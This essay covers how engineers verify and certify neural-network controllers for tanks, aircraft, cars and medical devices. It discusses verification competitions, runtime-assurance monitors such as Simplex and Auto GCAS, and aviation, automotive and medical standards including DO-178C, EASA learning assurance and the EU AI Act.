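The number of state variables doesn't explain these results. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to follow 500 steps, and the overestimates accumulate. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its curved speed limit. In simulations the spacecraft seems to behave well, but the set of possible states calculated by one tool grows until it is useless. Another tool could prove the property only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

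Training a controller with verification in mind can also make it faster to verify. For one of the plants, a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

The four tools were tested on the same 12 plants as in 2025 and proved and disproved essentially the same things, though one had become much faster. These proofs also cover short periods, from less than a second to 40 seconds, whereas a proof using an invariant set covers all time.

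### What stays outside the proof

A proof shows only that a controller meets its specification, which may leave out something users care about. A tank controller that made the water level swing constantly between the two ends of the allowed range would satisfy "stay within one unit of the target" but frustrate its users. People also tend to specify properties that their tools can handle. Until this year, the competition's standard specification language could not express a property that linked several networks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of expressible properties, along with scale, among the field's current challenges.

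The plant model can contain errors that are less obvious than a wrong outflow for the tank. Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools for checking whether a controller brings a pendulum into a required range in time. Three modeled the controller as acting every 0.05 seconds and proved that it does. The fourth modeled the same controller as reacting continuously and found a case where the pendulum arrives too late.

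Another plant is a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS X, in which a pilot follows the advice of a set of neural networks. The aircraft avoids a near collision for two of four starting climb rates if the pilot always chooses the middle allowed acceleration, but for only one if the pilot always chooses the worst.

Researchers sometimes simplify the model of the plant so that verification tools can handle it. In the drone cases that alpha-beta-CROWN settled, a small neural network approximates the drone's physics. The proof therefore applies to a real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the network's predictions and the drone's behavior.

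Rounding is a smaller problem. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but a processor keeps only a limited number of digits, so (e + 1) − e may not equal exactly 1. The tank's proof has a margin of at least 0.2 at each end of the range, so rounding could hardly matter there. It matters when a property holds or fails only narrowly, and Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples that depend on the last few digits.

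The verifier may also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong, including the winner, which gave one. The highest count was 955, largely because of a last-minute bug in the code that tool used to report counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers, although its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

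The competition can miss false proofs, because it usually detects them only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 vision transformer properties hold, while the overall winner could prove only 123. Nobody has found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the designers of those cases had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The organizers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as the developers of CompCert and seL4 did for hand-written code.

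### Which limits are special to networks?

All of these limits also apply to proofs about hand-written code. The tank's network computes the same function as three written rules, so the proof above also applies to the rules, and both fail at an outflow of 0.6. A hand-written program that calculates with decimals also has rounding errors, and programs that verify code can have bugs too.

The main difference is that programmers write code in parts, each with its own purpose, so they can specify and prove one part at a time. A network's layers have no separate specifications, so a verifier usually has to deal with the whole network at once. But a small network has no memory errors or endless loops to rule out, and its proof can be almost fully automatic. The seL4 team's proof took years of expert work, while the ACAS Xu checks now take seconds. The fact that a controller is learned is therefore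 no great obstacle to proof if it is small and has a few meaningful inputs.

### Cameras

Camera input is a much greater obstacle to proof, for hand-written code as well as learned controllers, because nobody can specify exactly which images show a pedestrian. Verifiers therefore usually prove that small changes to a given photograph don't change the network's output. If the network has misclassified the photograph, the proof may show only that it will also misclassify slightly changed versions.

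One alternative is to replace the camera with a second network that generates images. One set of competition cases does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network takes only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 cases. But the results cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera might capture a puddle or a patch of glare that the generator can't reproduce. The tools also checked only whether the controller's output stays close to that of a simpler formula, not whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

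The vision-language-action models in newer cars combine these difficulties. They typically have billions of weights, take in several images at a time, and use the kind of transformer layers that kept verifiers from settling many of the small competition cases. A closed-loop proof would also need a model of how the images change as the car moves and how other drivers respond.

For these reasons, Zheng and colleagues recommend proving properties of smaller components rather than trying to verify such a model as a whole. The model would pass these components an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties. An engineer could then prove, for example, that a car keeps a safe gap as long as its estimate of the distance ahead is wrong by no more than half a meter. Testing would still be needed to find out whether the estimate is that accurate in rain or at night.

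## Can a simple rule-based monitor make a learned controller safe?

Nobody can yet prove that a network with billions of weights will drive or fly safely, but a safety proof doesn't have to cover the network itself. Engineers can put a small, trusted program between the network and the system it controls to check every action before it takes effect. This arrangement, called runtime assurance, combines a main controller that performs well but is unproven, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches to the backup or corrects the action when the system is approaching an unsafe state.

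### From Simplex to an aircraft standard

Seto, Sha and colleagues proposed this pattern, called Simplex, in 1998 as a way to upgrade control systems while they were running. Sha summed it up in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity." The pattern was meant for complicated software in general, so it applies to hand-written controllers as well as learned ones.

The standards organization ASTM published a version for drones in 2017, called F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving the main controller safe during design, and one of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain two of its main requirements, based on a late draft:

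- The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the same level of assurance that the main controller would have needed on its own.
- In every condition where the main controller operates, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehavior and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, engineers have to add it or forbid the aircraft to operate there.

The backup may perform worse than the main controller, and it can be a human pilot. ASTM also expects that companies can upgrade the main controller after certification with few changes to the approval. Evidence about a separate monitor and backup can remain valid after engineers retrain the network.

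### A monitor for the tank

Suppose a large, unverified network now controls the water tank from earlier. As before, e is the target level minus the actual level, u is the valve opening, and

next e = e − 0.5 × u + d

where d is the outflow. Engineers know that d stays between 0.2 and 0.4, and they want to keep e between −1 and 1.

At e = 0.9 the water is close to its lower limit, so the worst case is the largest outflow. The next e is then 0.9 − 0.5 × u + 0.4, which is at most 1 only if u is at least 0.6. If the network proposes less, the monitor has to raise it. At e = −0.9 the water is close to its upper limit, the worst case is the smallest outflow, and u can be at most 0.6. For any level in the range, the safe openings are

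2e − 1.2 ≤ u ≤ 2e + 2.4

and the valve can always provide one of them. Even at e = 1 it needs to be only 80% open. These two inequalities are the whole monitor, and they keep the modeled tank in range whatever the network proposes.

If the outflow can reach 0.6, the required opening at e = 1 is 1.2, which no valve can provide. No monitor can help if the outflow can stay at 0.6 indefinitely. But suppose peaks last at most three steps, with at least three ordinary steps between them. With the valve fully open, e rises by 0.1 per step during a peak, so e must be no higher than 0.7 when the peak begins. Since a peak could begin at any time, the monitor has to require a 60% opening at e = 0.5, rather than waiting until e = 0.9.

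*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about aircraft. An aircraft can be within its limits but in a state where no controller can avoid breaking them, such as a steep dive just above its minimum altitude. The monitor therefore has to keep the aircraft inside a smaller region that the backup can prevent it from leaving, called an invariant set.

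### Switching, correcting and removing actions

Suppose the network proposes opening the valve 20% at e = 0.9. Engineers can design the monitor to respond in several ways.

| Response | Valve opening | Highest possible next e |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 20% | 1.2 (out of range) |
| Switch to a backup that opens the valve fully | 100% | 0.8 |
| Make the smallest safe correction | 60% | 1.0 |
| Remove unsafe choices from five fixed settings | 75% or 100% | 0.925 or 0.8 |

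Switching is the original Simplex design. It is simple, but it discards the network's action completely, and the system can flip rapidly between controllers near the threshold.

A safety filter makes the smallest safe correction. If n is the network's proposal, the tank's filter solves this problem at every step:

minimize (u − n)²
subject to −1 ≤ e − 0.5 × u + d ≤ 1 for every d from 0.2 to 0.4, and 0 ≤ u ≤ 1

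For a plant that changes continuously and may have several controls, the usual form is

minimize ‖u − n‖²
subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0, with u within the actuators' limits

Here x is the plant's state, and f(x) + g(x)u is how fast the state changes under action u. The barrier function h measures the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. (The barrier function in the tank's proof has the opposite sign.) The first term of the constraint is the rate at which the margin changes. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give this condition and require α to be an increasing function that is zero at zero. If α(h) = h, for example, a margin of 0.5 can shrink by at most 0.5 per second, and a margin of zero can't shrink at all. The constraint is linear in u, so a computer can solve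 the problem quickly.

A shield suits a controller that chooses from a list of actions. The shield removes the unsafe actions, and the network takes the one it scores highest among the rest. Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that the network can learn by trial and error without, for example, overfilling a tank.

Monitors also have to act early enough. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor calculates where the plant could soon go and checks whether a learned barrier function is valid there. This is much less work than checking every state in advance. With 100 points per variable, a plant with six state variables has a trillion points to check, while a single path may need only 100. But if a car needs three seconds to stop and the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to check 3.2 seconds ahead and finish within 0.1 seconds.

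### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The rule-based monitor with the best service record supervises human pilots. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Engineers had already tried six warning systems, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that these did not change the accident rate. A warning can't save an unconscious pilot, and the warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

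The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control instead. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, at about five times the force of gravity according to the U.S. Air Force. Fighter Sweep describes a student pilot who lost control at about 17,000 feet and did not respond when told to pull up. The system recovered the aircraft at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

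The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision avoidance system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Before that, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the 3/r rule gives 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 activations.

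There seems to be no official figure for unnecessary activations. Some pilots complained about activations during strafing runs, and another, from a test squadron, told Fighter Sweep of three unnecessary activations in 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, 600 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year would have 360 a year, compared with about one save. Saving one pilot could still justify them, since an unnecessary pull-up usually wastes only a few seconds. But pilots had switched off the earlier systems, so they may also switch off a monitor that intervenes too often.

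Auto GCAS shows that a simple monitor can protect an aircraft when the main controller, here the pilot, is unreliable. It is weaker evidence that a monitor can do the same for a learned controller, which may get into danger in ways that pilots don't.

### Flight tests in 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails, a more flexible monitor, on the X-62, a modified F-16. A human pilot was again the main controller and was told to try to break the limits.

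1. It predicted the aircraft's path if the backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, began immediately.
2. It found the smallest margin to any limit along that path.
3. It blended the two commands, using (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = exp(−β × margin) and β is a constant that engineers choose.

If β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and all of it at zero, so control shifts gradually from the pilot to the backup as the margin shrinks.

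The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of restricted airspace in all 14 tests, but it slightly exceeded its g-force limits because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. It also bobbed up and down near the minimum altitude as the pilot kept pushing toward that limit. Reducing the pilot's control further would have made the flight smoother, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some control.

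AI agents have since flown the same aircraft. Defense One (2026) reports that in late 2025 one evaded a simulated missile while test pilots were on board. *USAF Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (Bailey, 2026) reports that an AI agent completed 27 intercepts of a crewed jet in eight flights in April 2026. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a companion program that month, which tested another company's AI agent and improved safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Neither Bailey nor Kohler reports how often the rules intervened, so these flights are evidence that AI agents can fly a fighter, but they don't show how much the rules contributed to safety.

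Removing the monitor in simulation can show how much it contributes to safety. The driving system Mosaic, for example, had two and a half times as many collisions without its simple checker and emergency braking. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) placed a small learned network alongside a conventional controller in a simulated F-18 that had to recover from loss of control. The combination gave the best overall results. The design's filter limits only how far and how fast the control surfaces move, so it protects against impossible commands but does not by itself keep the aircraft away from the ground.

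### Where monitors fail

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the goal as an architecture in which a learned component can behave unexpectedly without affecting safety. Whether a monitor achieves this depends on several things outside that component.

The first is the sensors. If the tank's true e is 0.9 but the sensor reads 0.6, the monitor allows the network to shut the valve, and e could reach 1.3. If engineers know that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.1, the monitor can assume the largest error and require an 80% opening at a reading of 0.9. An error with no known limit is much harder to allow for. F3269 therefore includes a component that checks incoming data before the monitor uses it, but the Qantas flight 72 accident shows that such checks can fail.

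A false reading can also make a monitor intervene when nothing is wrong, and a monitor with enough authority to prevent an accident can usually cause one. Something similar happened in both 737 MAX crashes, when a false reading made MCAS push the nose down.

The model of the plant matters as much as the sensors. The tank's monitor relies on the assumption that outflow stays below 0.4. Guardrails' predictions treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. Engineers can compensate for such errors with wider margins, but the monitor then intervenes more often.

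The system must also be able to reach a safe state. A tank can hold its level and an aircraft can usually turn away, but stopping a car is not always safe. Waymo's cars stalled in intersections during the San Francisco power cut, and the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

Safety rules can also conflict. Suppose a second rule in the tank's monitor limits the valve to 50% whenever the pump is hot. At e = 0.9 with a hot pump, the first rule requires at least 60% and the second allows at most 50%, so no action is permitted. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires evidence that a filter can satisfy all its constraints together.

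Finally, a monitor protects only against hazards that someone has written down. Auto GCAS does not prevent collisions with other aircraft, so its developers built a second system for those. During some of the Guardrails tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which no rule covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and angle of attack. Incomplete requirements like these also caused many of the failures of hand-written software.

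### What engineers still have to prove

With runtime assurance, much of what engineers must prove concerns hand-written rules rather than the network. Rowanhill and colleagues list what engineers would need to show for a neural flight controller behind a safety filter, including that the models of the aircraft and of disturbances such as wind are accurate enough, that delays are known, and that the barrier functions are derived correctly. For the safety constraints themselves, the evidence is a written specification, peer review and official approval, because nobody can prove by calculation that the constraints are the right ones.

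This is still a much smaller task than verifying a large network, and it also makes testing easier. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop one in 1,000 of those actions. An accident then happens about once in a million hours. Showing this directly would take three million hours without an accident, whereas testing the monitor would take about 3,000 staged emergencies without a failure. Engineers would also have to measure how often the network creates such emergencies, but that takes thousands of hours rather than millions.

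But the staged emergencies have to resemble the ones the network creates. A fault that affects both the network and the monitor, such as a failure in a shared sensor, could make the monitor fail just when it is needed.

Shared perception is a particular problem for cars, because a monitor that keeps a safe gap from every detected object can't protect objects the car fails to detect. Zheng and colleagues recommend a Simplex-style monitor for systems built on large AI models, but warn that perception errors carry over into the monitor's description of the scene.

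A monitor can avoid part of this problem by using simpler information than the main controller. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had detected her but kept reclassifying her. A monitor that braked for any solid object in the car's path, whatever its label, might have stopped or slowed the car. Such a monitor would also brake for some harmless objects, such as a drifting plastic bag, and engineers would have to decide how much unnecessary braking passengers and following drivers could tolerate.

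## What do current standards ask of learned controllers?

The monitor in a runtime assurance design is ordinary software, which aviation regulators have long known how to approve. They are still working out what evidence to require for the network that the monitor checks, as are regulators of cars and medical devices.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts programs by the worst effect a failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) through Level D (minor) to Level E (none). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, Level D software must meet 26, and Level E software has none to meet.

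1. Engineers write requirements and refine them until they are detailed enough to program from.
2. They link each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code to a requirement.
3. Reviewers check the requirements, the design and the code.
4. Testers write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and run them.
5. They measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision go both ways. At Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

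Suppose a program should open a valve if the water is low and the pump is cool. One test with low water and a cool pump and another with high water and a hot pump cover both outcomes, open and closed. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and." Level A also requires a test with low water and a hot pump, which would expose the mistake.

The fifth step helps find unintended behavior. Because the tests come from the requirements, any code they don't execute indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there.

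### Why this fails for a network

The code that runs a neural network multiplies, adds and applies a simple function such as ReLU, using the same few lines for every neuron. In the water tank network from earlier, the code's only decision is whether a neuron's input is positive. When the water is 0.4 units above the target, the first neuron's input is 0.6 and the second's is −0.4, so a single test covers both outcomes and satisfies even Level A's coverage rule. The three written rules that compute the same function need at least three tests. The network's coverage would be just as complete if faulty training made the valve open when the tank was full.

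Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, confirm that one test can cover 100% of a network's lines of code. Researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead, but Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, considers neuron coverage easy to achieve and not very meaningful. In the tank example, a single test with the water one unit below the target activates both neurons, but it doesn't check any situation in which the valve should be shut or partly open.

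Engineers also cannot trace requirements to a neural network's code, though the tiny tank network is an exception. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, points out that neither a network's weights nor the lines of code that run it represent design choices that engineers could trace to specific requirements.

Goodloe, who works at NASA, thinks the main obstacle is the lack of what he calls an actionable specification, one precise enough to tell whether an output is right. Although nobody can write one for recognizing a hummingbird, engineers can write one for avoiding aircraft collisions, and he argues that they can adapt established methods to a learned collision-avoidance system.

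### Learning assurance

The proposed replacement, learning assurance, comes largely from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and shifts much of the scrutiny from code to data. It consists of planned activities meant to justify confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the resulting model meets its requirements on data it hasn't seen.

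Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. EASA worked with the Swiss company Daedalean to develop a W-shaped process, which adds a second V for learning (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*).

1. Engineers write requirements for the system and for its learned part.
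2. They collect, label and check separate sets of data for training, for choosing between models and for the final test.
3. They decide how to train and how to measure success.
4. They train models and pick the best.
5. They evaluate that model on the test data and study its failures.
6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training.
7. They check that it still performs as well there, and that it runs fast enough.
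8. They check independently that everyone used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
9. They verify the whole system against its original requirements.

The data have to represent the operational design domain. If a runway camera will operate at dusk, the data must include images taken at dusk. Engineers also have to record how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data onward.

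EASA's draft guidance also requires a measurable guarantee of generalization, meaning performance on new inputs. One standard guarantee is

true error rate ≤ error rate on the test data + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test examples and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. A network that gets 0.5% of the test examples wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most 1.7%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as much data.

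The guarantee holds only if the test examples come from the same conditions as the inputs in service. This is a particular problem in a closed loop. A guarantee based on recorded drives would not have shown that PDM-Open, which predicted human driving well, would leave the road when it controlled the car.

### Explanations for engineers and pilots

EASA distinguishes between two kinds of explanation. Development explainability gives engineers and certifiers enough technical detail to find faults and justify the model's behavior. Operational explainability gives pilots and air traffic controllers understandable, relevant information about how the system reached its result, at the right time and level of detail. The system must also record data for monitoring and accident investigations.

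Bezzecchi and colleagues list heatmaps and rules extracted from the network as possible ways to explain it. But some of these heatmaps, called saliency maps, barely change when researchers replace many of the network's weights with random numbers. A regulator who accepts a heatmap without this test could be accepting one that reflects little of what the network learned. When engineers can't fully explain a model, EASA expects additional safety measures.

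Goodloe doubts that explanations contribute much to assurance. He thinks it is sound engineering to equip learned systems with a flight recorder, but the recorder helps mainly after an accident. Technical explanations help developers improve a product, but he finds it unclear how they affect the case for approving it. He also warns that explanations for users may increase their trust in an untrustworthy system.

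### What has been published so far

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026) and cover systems that assist people or work with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that organizations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records. A system could not keep learning in operation, and EASA would at first limit how critical its function could be.

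A second proposal is meant to apply these general rules to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them by September. The second proposal had not appeared by then either.

The matching industry standard is also late. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing the standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 at SAE), since 2019. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) says regulators are expected to accept compliance with it as compliance with EASA's coming rules. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target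 of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will apply only up to Level C, and only to models trained on labeled examples and then frozen. A controller trained by imitation could qualify, but one trained by reinforcement learning, such as the racing drone's, could not. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. EASA (2026) has already added reinforcement learning to its own draft guidance, which it released for comment in June 2026. The draft also adds advanced automation, including operations with no person present.

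That version also covers symbolic AI, which includes expert systems such as MYCIN. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 summary of the version's opening chapters, explains that EASA separates these systems from ordinary rule-based programs because a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from the stored knowledge. EASA therefore does not treat readable rules as sufficient, and XCON's maintainers, who could read every rule, probably would not have either.

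### Reading runway signs

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tested how far the existing rules can be applied to machine learning. They built a neural network that finds airport signs in camera images and considered three uses for it. As a pilot's aid that reads signs aloud, it would need only Level D, because the pilot can still see the signs. As a monitor that brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, it would need Level C. On an aircraft with no pilot, it would need Level B or A.

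They then took the network through DO-178C's development and verification objectives for Level D. The table shows the main evidence.

| Objective | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Requirements exist | A written list, including a requirement to find more than 95% of signs, together with the training images |
| Requirements are accurate and consistent | Colleagues reviewed the list and the images |
| The program meets the requirements | Tests on about 150 images from a flight simulator and 50 real ones |
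| The program copes with abnormal inputs | Tests with poor light, poor visibility, and objects that carry text but aren't signs |
| The tests cover every requirement | Test images sorted into folders named after the requirements, which colleagues reviewed |

The network found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test images, and Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that it could meet all the necessary Level D objectives. The product was hypothetical, and no regulator assessed their conclusion. They left out tests on aircraft hardware, which they considered no different for a network.

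The evidence is weak by the standards of learning assurance. Even if the network made no mistakes on the 50 real images, the 3/r rule would give 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 6% of signs, and to find more than 95% of signs it must miss fewer than 5%. The researchers also studied failures on the test images and retrained the network until it passed. Cima and colleagues warn that repeated use of test data can invalidate a generalization guarantee unless engineers carefully control that reuse.

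The network could pass largely because Level D doesn't require code coverage or detailed low-level requirements. For Level C, Dmitriev and colleagues suggest several substitutes, such as combining dissimilar systems so that each needs only Level D. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for caution, since dissimilar systems may still fail together.

Collins Aerospace has since taken a similar route with a real product, a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include a Collins engineer, report that the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved a document explaining how such evidence could satisfy its rules at Level D. This network is easier to check than one that reads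 signs, because engineers can compare its advice with the original algorithm's.

### Cars and medical devices

Standards for cars rely less on a fixed list of objectives and more on safety cases. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles and extends older standards on faults and on hazards that arise without a fault. UL 4600 (first published in 2020) covers the whole autonomous vehicle. The UN regulation on automated driving systems requires a vehicle to be about as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

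The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will retrain and test the software, and what risks the changes bring. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

| Document | Main evidence | Who checks it | Who receives an explanation |
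|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, analysis of the data, tests and monitoring in use | The company or an assessor it hires | Mainly engineers, where it supports the safety argument |
| UL 4600 | A safety case and measurements of how well it holds up in use | Assessors independent of the design team | Assessors, through the safety case |
| UN regulation | A safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, track and road tests, and reports from service | A national approval authority | Users, about the system's limits, and authorities, through recorded data |
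| FDA change plan | A list of planned changes, a test protocol and a risk assessment | The FDA reviews the plan, and the company runs the tests | Users, about what the device does and what has changed |

Only some of these documents are binding. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, so a company chooses its own safety target and has to justify it.

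None of the four requires a general explanation of how a network reaches each decision. However, an explanation can determine whether the FDA regulates a medical program. US law exempts some software that advises doctors if they can independently review the basis for its advice. A program like MYCIN might qualify. An insulin pump's controller could not, because it acts on a sensor's signals instead of advising a doctor.

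The FDA's plans address the doubt that each update casts on earlier evidence, a problem that also affects driverless cars. Suppose a company wants to retrain a network that detects meals from glucose readings. Its plan could require the new version to detect at least as many meals as the old one, with no more false alarms, on data that neither version has seen. If the new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. This kind of test can catch a drop in ordinary performance, but it will probably miss a new fault that appears once in 100,000 meals.

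Medical regulators have also accepted controllers that adapt while in use, which EASA would forbid in an aircraft. In 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet, an insulin system that continually adjusts its doses to the person wearing it. In a 13-week randomized trial with 326 people, a standard measure of average blood sugar fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with ordinary care. Aircraft makers can't run this kind of trial for catastrophic failures because such failures are too rare.

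### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that the organizations using them can interpret their output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, the human oversight it needs and, where applicable, what information it can provide to help explain its output. The system must also keep logs automatically.

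These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as safety components in water, gas and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For aircraft and cars, the EU instead writes the Act's requirements into the safety rules for those sectors, which is why EASA is drafting its proposals.

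The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, such as a refused loan. But this right doesn't cover critical infrastructure or AI in regulated products. A resident whose water supply failed could not use the right to demand an explanation of the controller's decision, and neither could a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. Providers of AI for water and power systems can also assess their own compliance.

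### Is the bar higher for learned systems?

The AI Act can treat two controllers differently even if they compute the same function, because it does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. If the tank belonged to a public water supply, three rules written by an engineer would fall outside the Act, but an equivalent network fitted to an operator's logs could be covered. The Act uses how a controller was made as a rough guide to how well people understand it, which works poorly for very small networks.

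The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that AI should not face stricter safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. The association represents American manufacturers, who would benefit from this, but the principle is reasonable. EASA similarly says it aims to maintain existing safety levels, and it asks for different evidence because the usual kind is not available for neural networks.

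The Level C cap in the first edition of ED-324 would exclude learned collision-avoidance software for airliners, which has to meet Level B, however strong the evidence for it. Networks like those of ACAS Xu would be excluded even though automatic tools can now settle all the standard questions about them, and few hand-written programs have proofs of that kind. The cap makes sense for camera networks, but there is a good case for exempting small networks with precise specifications.

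According to the summary of EASA's June draft, the agency could lower a system's required level by one step if the system makes flying safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic.

### Process or performance?

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes how engineers develop a model rather than the finished model that flies. The FAA would prefer requirements, each supported by evidence, for the deployed model's precision, expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and behavior outside its intended conditions. The history of DO-178B supports this concern, because airliner software has a good record but nobody has shown which of the standard's required activities produced it.

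Whether performance evidence can replace process evidence depends on the software level. A failure that Level C software could cause should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this directly takes 300,000 hours without a failure, though realistic simulation and recorded flights could supply much of that. Level A would take three billion hours. At the levels where regulators now accept networks, they could therefore require much more performance evidence than in the runway-sign example. At Level A, they would still need proof, a trusted monitor or confidence in the development process.

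*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical approach to certification and argues that formal verification becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. That limit is too low for some narrow properties, which verifiers have proved or disproved for a far larger image network.

The FAA is also looking beyond Level C. A July 2026 report it sponsored, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, uses "overarching properties" instead of a fixed list of activities. Under this approach, developers must show that they defined the right behavior, that the system behaves as defined, and that anything extra does no unacceptable harm. The third property is the hardest to show for a network because it concerns the unintended behavior that code coverage was meant to help find.

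### What the rules leave out

Some pilots think the proposals could permit too much. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for safety systems if people can't understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out large networks even where they save lives, and pilots can't fully report how they make quick decisions either. The association also demands that calling a system "AI" never justify weaker control, which is easier to defend.

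A more important gap for controllers is that learning assurance was developed around networks that label or estimate things. Engineers can test such a network one example at a time, as Dmitriev and colleagues did. A controller needs closed-loop requirements and tests, which they left for future work. ED-324's first edition also excludes reinforcement learning, so it will offer little guidance on many of the controllers for which closed-loop tests matter most.
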